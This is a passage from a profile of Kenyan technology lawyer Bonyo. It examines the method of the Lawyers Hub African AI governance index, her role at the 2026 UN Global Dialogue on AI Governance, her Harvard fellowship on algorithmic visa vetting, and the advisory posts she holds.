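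Having two people score each country independently would expose much of this. But if each of the 97 fellows scored only a home country, at least 11 states would have had no more than one scorer. Lawyers Hub could have asked fellows to check one another's countries, or had its own staff do it. It credits no outside reviewers in its description of the research.

The scorers' experience is another concern. Lawyers Hub calls the fellows "top-tier", but Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2026) describes the 2026 fellowship as a three-month programme for "emerging and mid-career professionals". That call for applicants, dated 23 March, doesn't mention the index, so some or all of the scorers may have come from earlier groups. If the 2026 fellows did the scoring, selecting them and scoring the index took fifteen weeks at most. The assessment period was still open on 12 June, less than four weeks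 before the launch.

The index's best safeguard is its links to evidence. An outsider can follow them to judge whether a score is fair, which is impossible when an index relies on unpublished expert opinion. Lawyers Hub calls the index "fully auditable", and an audit of even five countries by people who did not work on the original scoring would be very useful.

The gap between strategy and implementation would remain despite most of these problems. It compares pillar scores before they are weighted, and a fellow who scored everything generously would raise both. The indicators themselves are probably the main source of distortion. Publishing a strategy takes one decision, while implementing it takes years of spending, so almost any country would score higher on strategy. The gap is therefore real but not unique to Africa. *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?* (Muriithi,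 2026) reports that the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI found that nearly every government had made some commitment to responsible AI, but that the average score for implementation was 35 out of 100.

That global index contains more than 100,000 data points, according to its producer, the Global Center on AI Governance. It covers 39 African countries, so Lawyers Hub mainly adds the other fifteen, along with criteria drawn from African treaties and policies.

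Kenya would be a good test of whether the two indexes agree. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2025, and Onunwa and Shehu placed it just behind the leaders, Egypt and Ethiopia. Financial Nigeria reported that the global index put Kenya among only six African countries above the world average. Kenya should rank near the top of the Lawyers Hub index if both teams measured roughly the same thing.

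### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN meeting in Geneva was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The General Assembly created the Dialogue as a forum for all governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss AI. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes its work as sharing lessons and discussing cooperation, which falls short of making binding rules.

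Bonyo co-chaired the human rights cluster, one of the Dialogue's thematic groups, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue as a whole. *AI Futures* (2026), a guide from the African policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, announced before the meeting that she had been selected as a thematic chair, but didn't name the theme. Muriithi heard her speak at the Dialogue in Geneva. These three sources make the role one of her better-supported appointments.

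The participants disagreed about human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes Kenya, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Bonyo was helping to lead the discussion of human rights, even though her country's bloc had left them out. EJIL: Talk! considered agreement on access to AI technology more likely.

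### Her own statements on AI

There are few dated statements on AI by Bonyo herself, and the conclusions of the index are those of Lawyers Hub as an organisation. On 8 March 2024, International Women's Day, OECD.AI published her article "Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa". The title gives her basic position, that governments should design AI policy with women in mind. She edited the August 2024 report with two colleagues, so it reflects her own views less directly. But its call for Africa to borrow selectively from foreign rules closely matches what she had told interviewers about data protection.

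Muriithi recalled Bonyo saying at the Dialogue that more than half of the world's conversations on AI governance take place in Geneva, while Africans face some of the highest visa refusal rates when they try to attend. The figure for Geneva depends on what counts as a conversation, and Muriithi gives no source for it. Governments publish visa refusal rates, so that claim is easier to check. Her point holds even if Geneva's share is much lower than half, because people who can't get a visa can't take part in person. Moving the meeting may not help much, since the next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027 and most African participants will need American visas.

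### The Harvard project

Her 2026–27 fellowship at Harvard is also about visas. Her project is called "The age of surveillance mobility: Visa regimes, algorithmic vetting and the extraction imperative". Algorithmic vetting means using software to sort applicants or judge the risk of admitting them.

The title borrows from Shoshana Zuboff, Bonyo's fellow member of the Real Facebook Oversight Board. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff uses "extraction imperative" for the pressure on technology companies to collect ever more data about people's behaviour. Bonyo seems to apply the idea to borders, where applicants hand over fingerprints, bank statements and travel histories, and usually lose their fee if they are refused.

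The subject suits a former immigration lawyer who then worked on digital identity. Evidence will be hard to get because governments rarely explain how their vetting software works, and no one can tell from high refusal rates alone whether an algorithm, an official or the entry rules caused them.

### Posts as of December 2026

Bonyo's other posts are mostly advisory. Harvard has the fullest list, and it is the only source here for several of them.

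| Post | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive, Lawyers Hub | Current | Harvard Kennedy School |
| Founder, Bonyo Law | Current | Harvard Kennedy School |
| Technology and Human Rights Fellow, Harvard | Current, 2026–27 | Harvard Kennedy School |
| African Union AI working group | Current | Harvard Kennedy School |
| UN working group on data governance | Appointed 2025, no end date given | Harvard Kennedy School |
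| International Ambassadors Council, Responsible AI UK | Appointed 2025, no end date given | Harvard Kennedy School |
| World Economic Forum council on technology policy | Past, 2023–25 | World Economic Forum |
| World Economic Forum council on autonomous systems | Probably past, 2025–26 | Harvard Kennedy School |
| G20 digital working group | Past | Harvard Kennedy School |

Alongside her policy work, Bonyo still has a commercial legal practice, Bonyo Law, a small technology law firm in Nairobi with clients in Africa and elsewhere. A lawyer who advises technology companies and also helps governments write the rules for them can have a conflict of interest. Whether Bonyo has one depends on her clients, and law firms seldom disclose who their clients are.

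The African Union's group works on a shared African approach to AI. The UN group, part of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners to recommend principles for governing data. Neither group can pass laws, but their members have a say before governments agree on a text.

The website of Responsible AI UK, a British research and training programme, has a standard biography of Bonyo from about 2024. It predates her appointment as ambassador, so its omission of the role means little.

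The World Economic Forum's councils are panels of invited experts who advise the Forum and exchange ideas. The Forum confirms Bonyo's place on the technology policy council but doesn't mention the one on autonomous systems, which covers machines that act without constant human control. Its page still lists her as a member of the G20 group, while Harvard's biography lists that as a former post. Harvard is probably right because its biography is more recent.

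In 2024 she also served in a UN initiative on safeguards for digital public infrastructure, the identity, payment and data systems that many public services share. That September she spoke on digital cooperation at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York, where world leaders adopted commitments on digital technology and AI.

### The 2024 award and the microcredit study

In 2024, the Center for AI and Digital Policy gave Bonyo its AI Policy Leader Award in the business category, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The center is an American research and advocacy group that publishes its own comparison of national AI policies. Bonyo is better known for public policy than for business, but Lawyers Hub has supported startups from the beginning.

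Her academic publications include a co-authored study of how Kenya regulates digital microcredit, small loans taken out and repaid by phone, published in 2025 in *Finance and Society*, a Cambridge University Press journal. Lawyers Hub covered digital lending before AI became its main subject. The two raise some of the same problems, because lenders may use personal data and automated scoring to decide who gets a loan.
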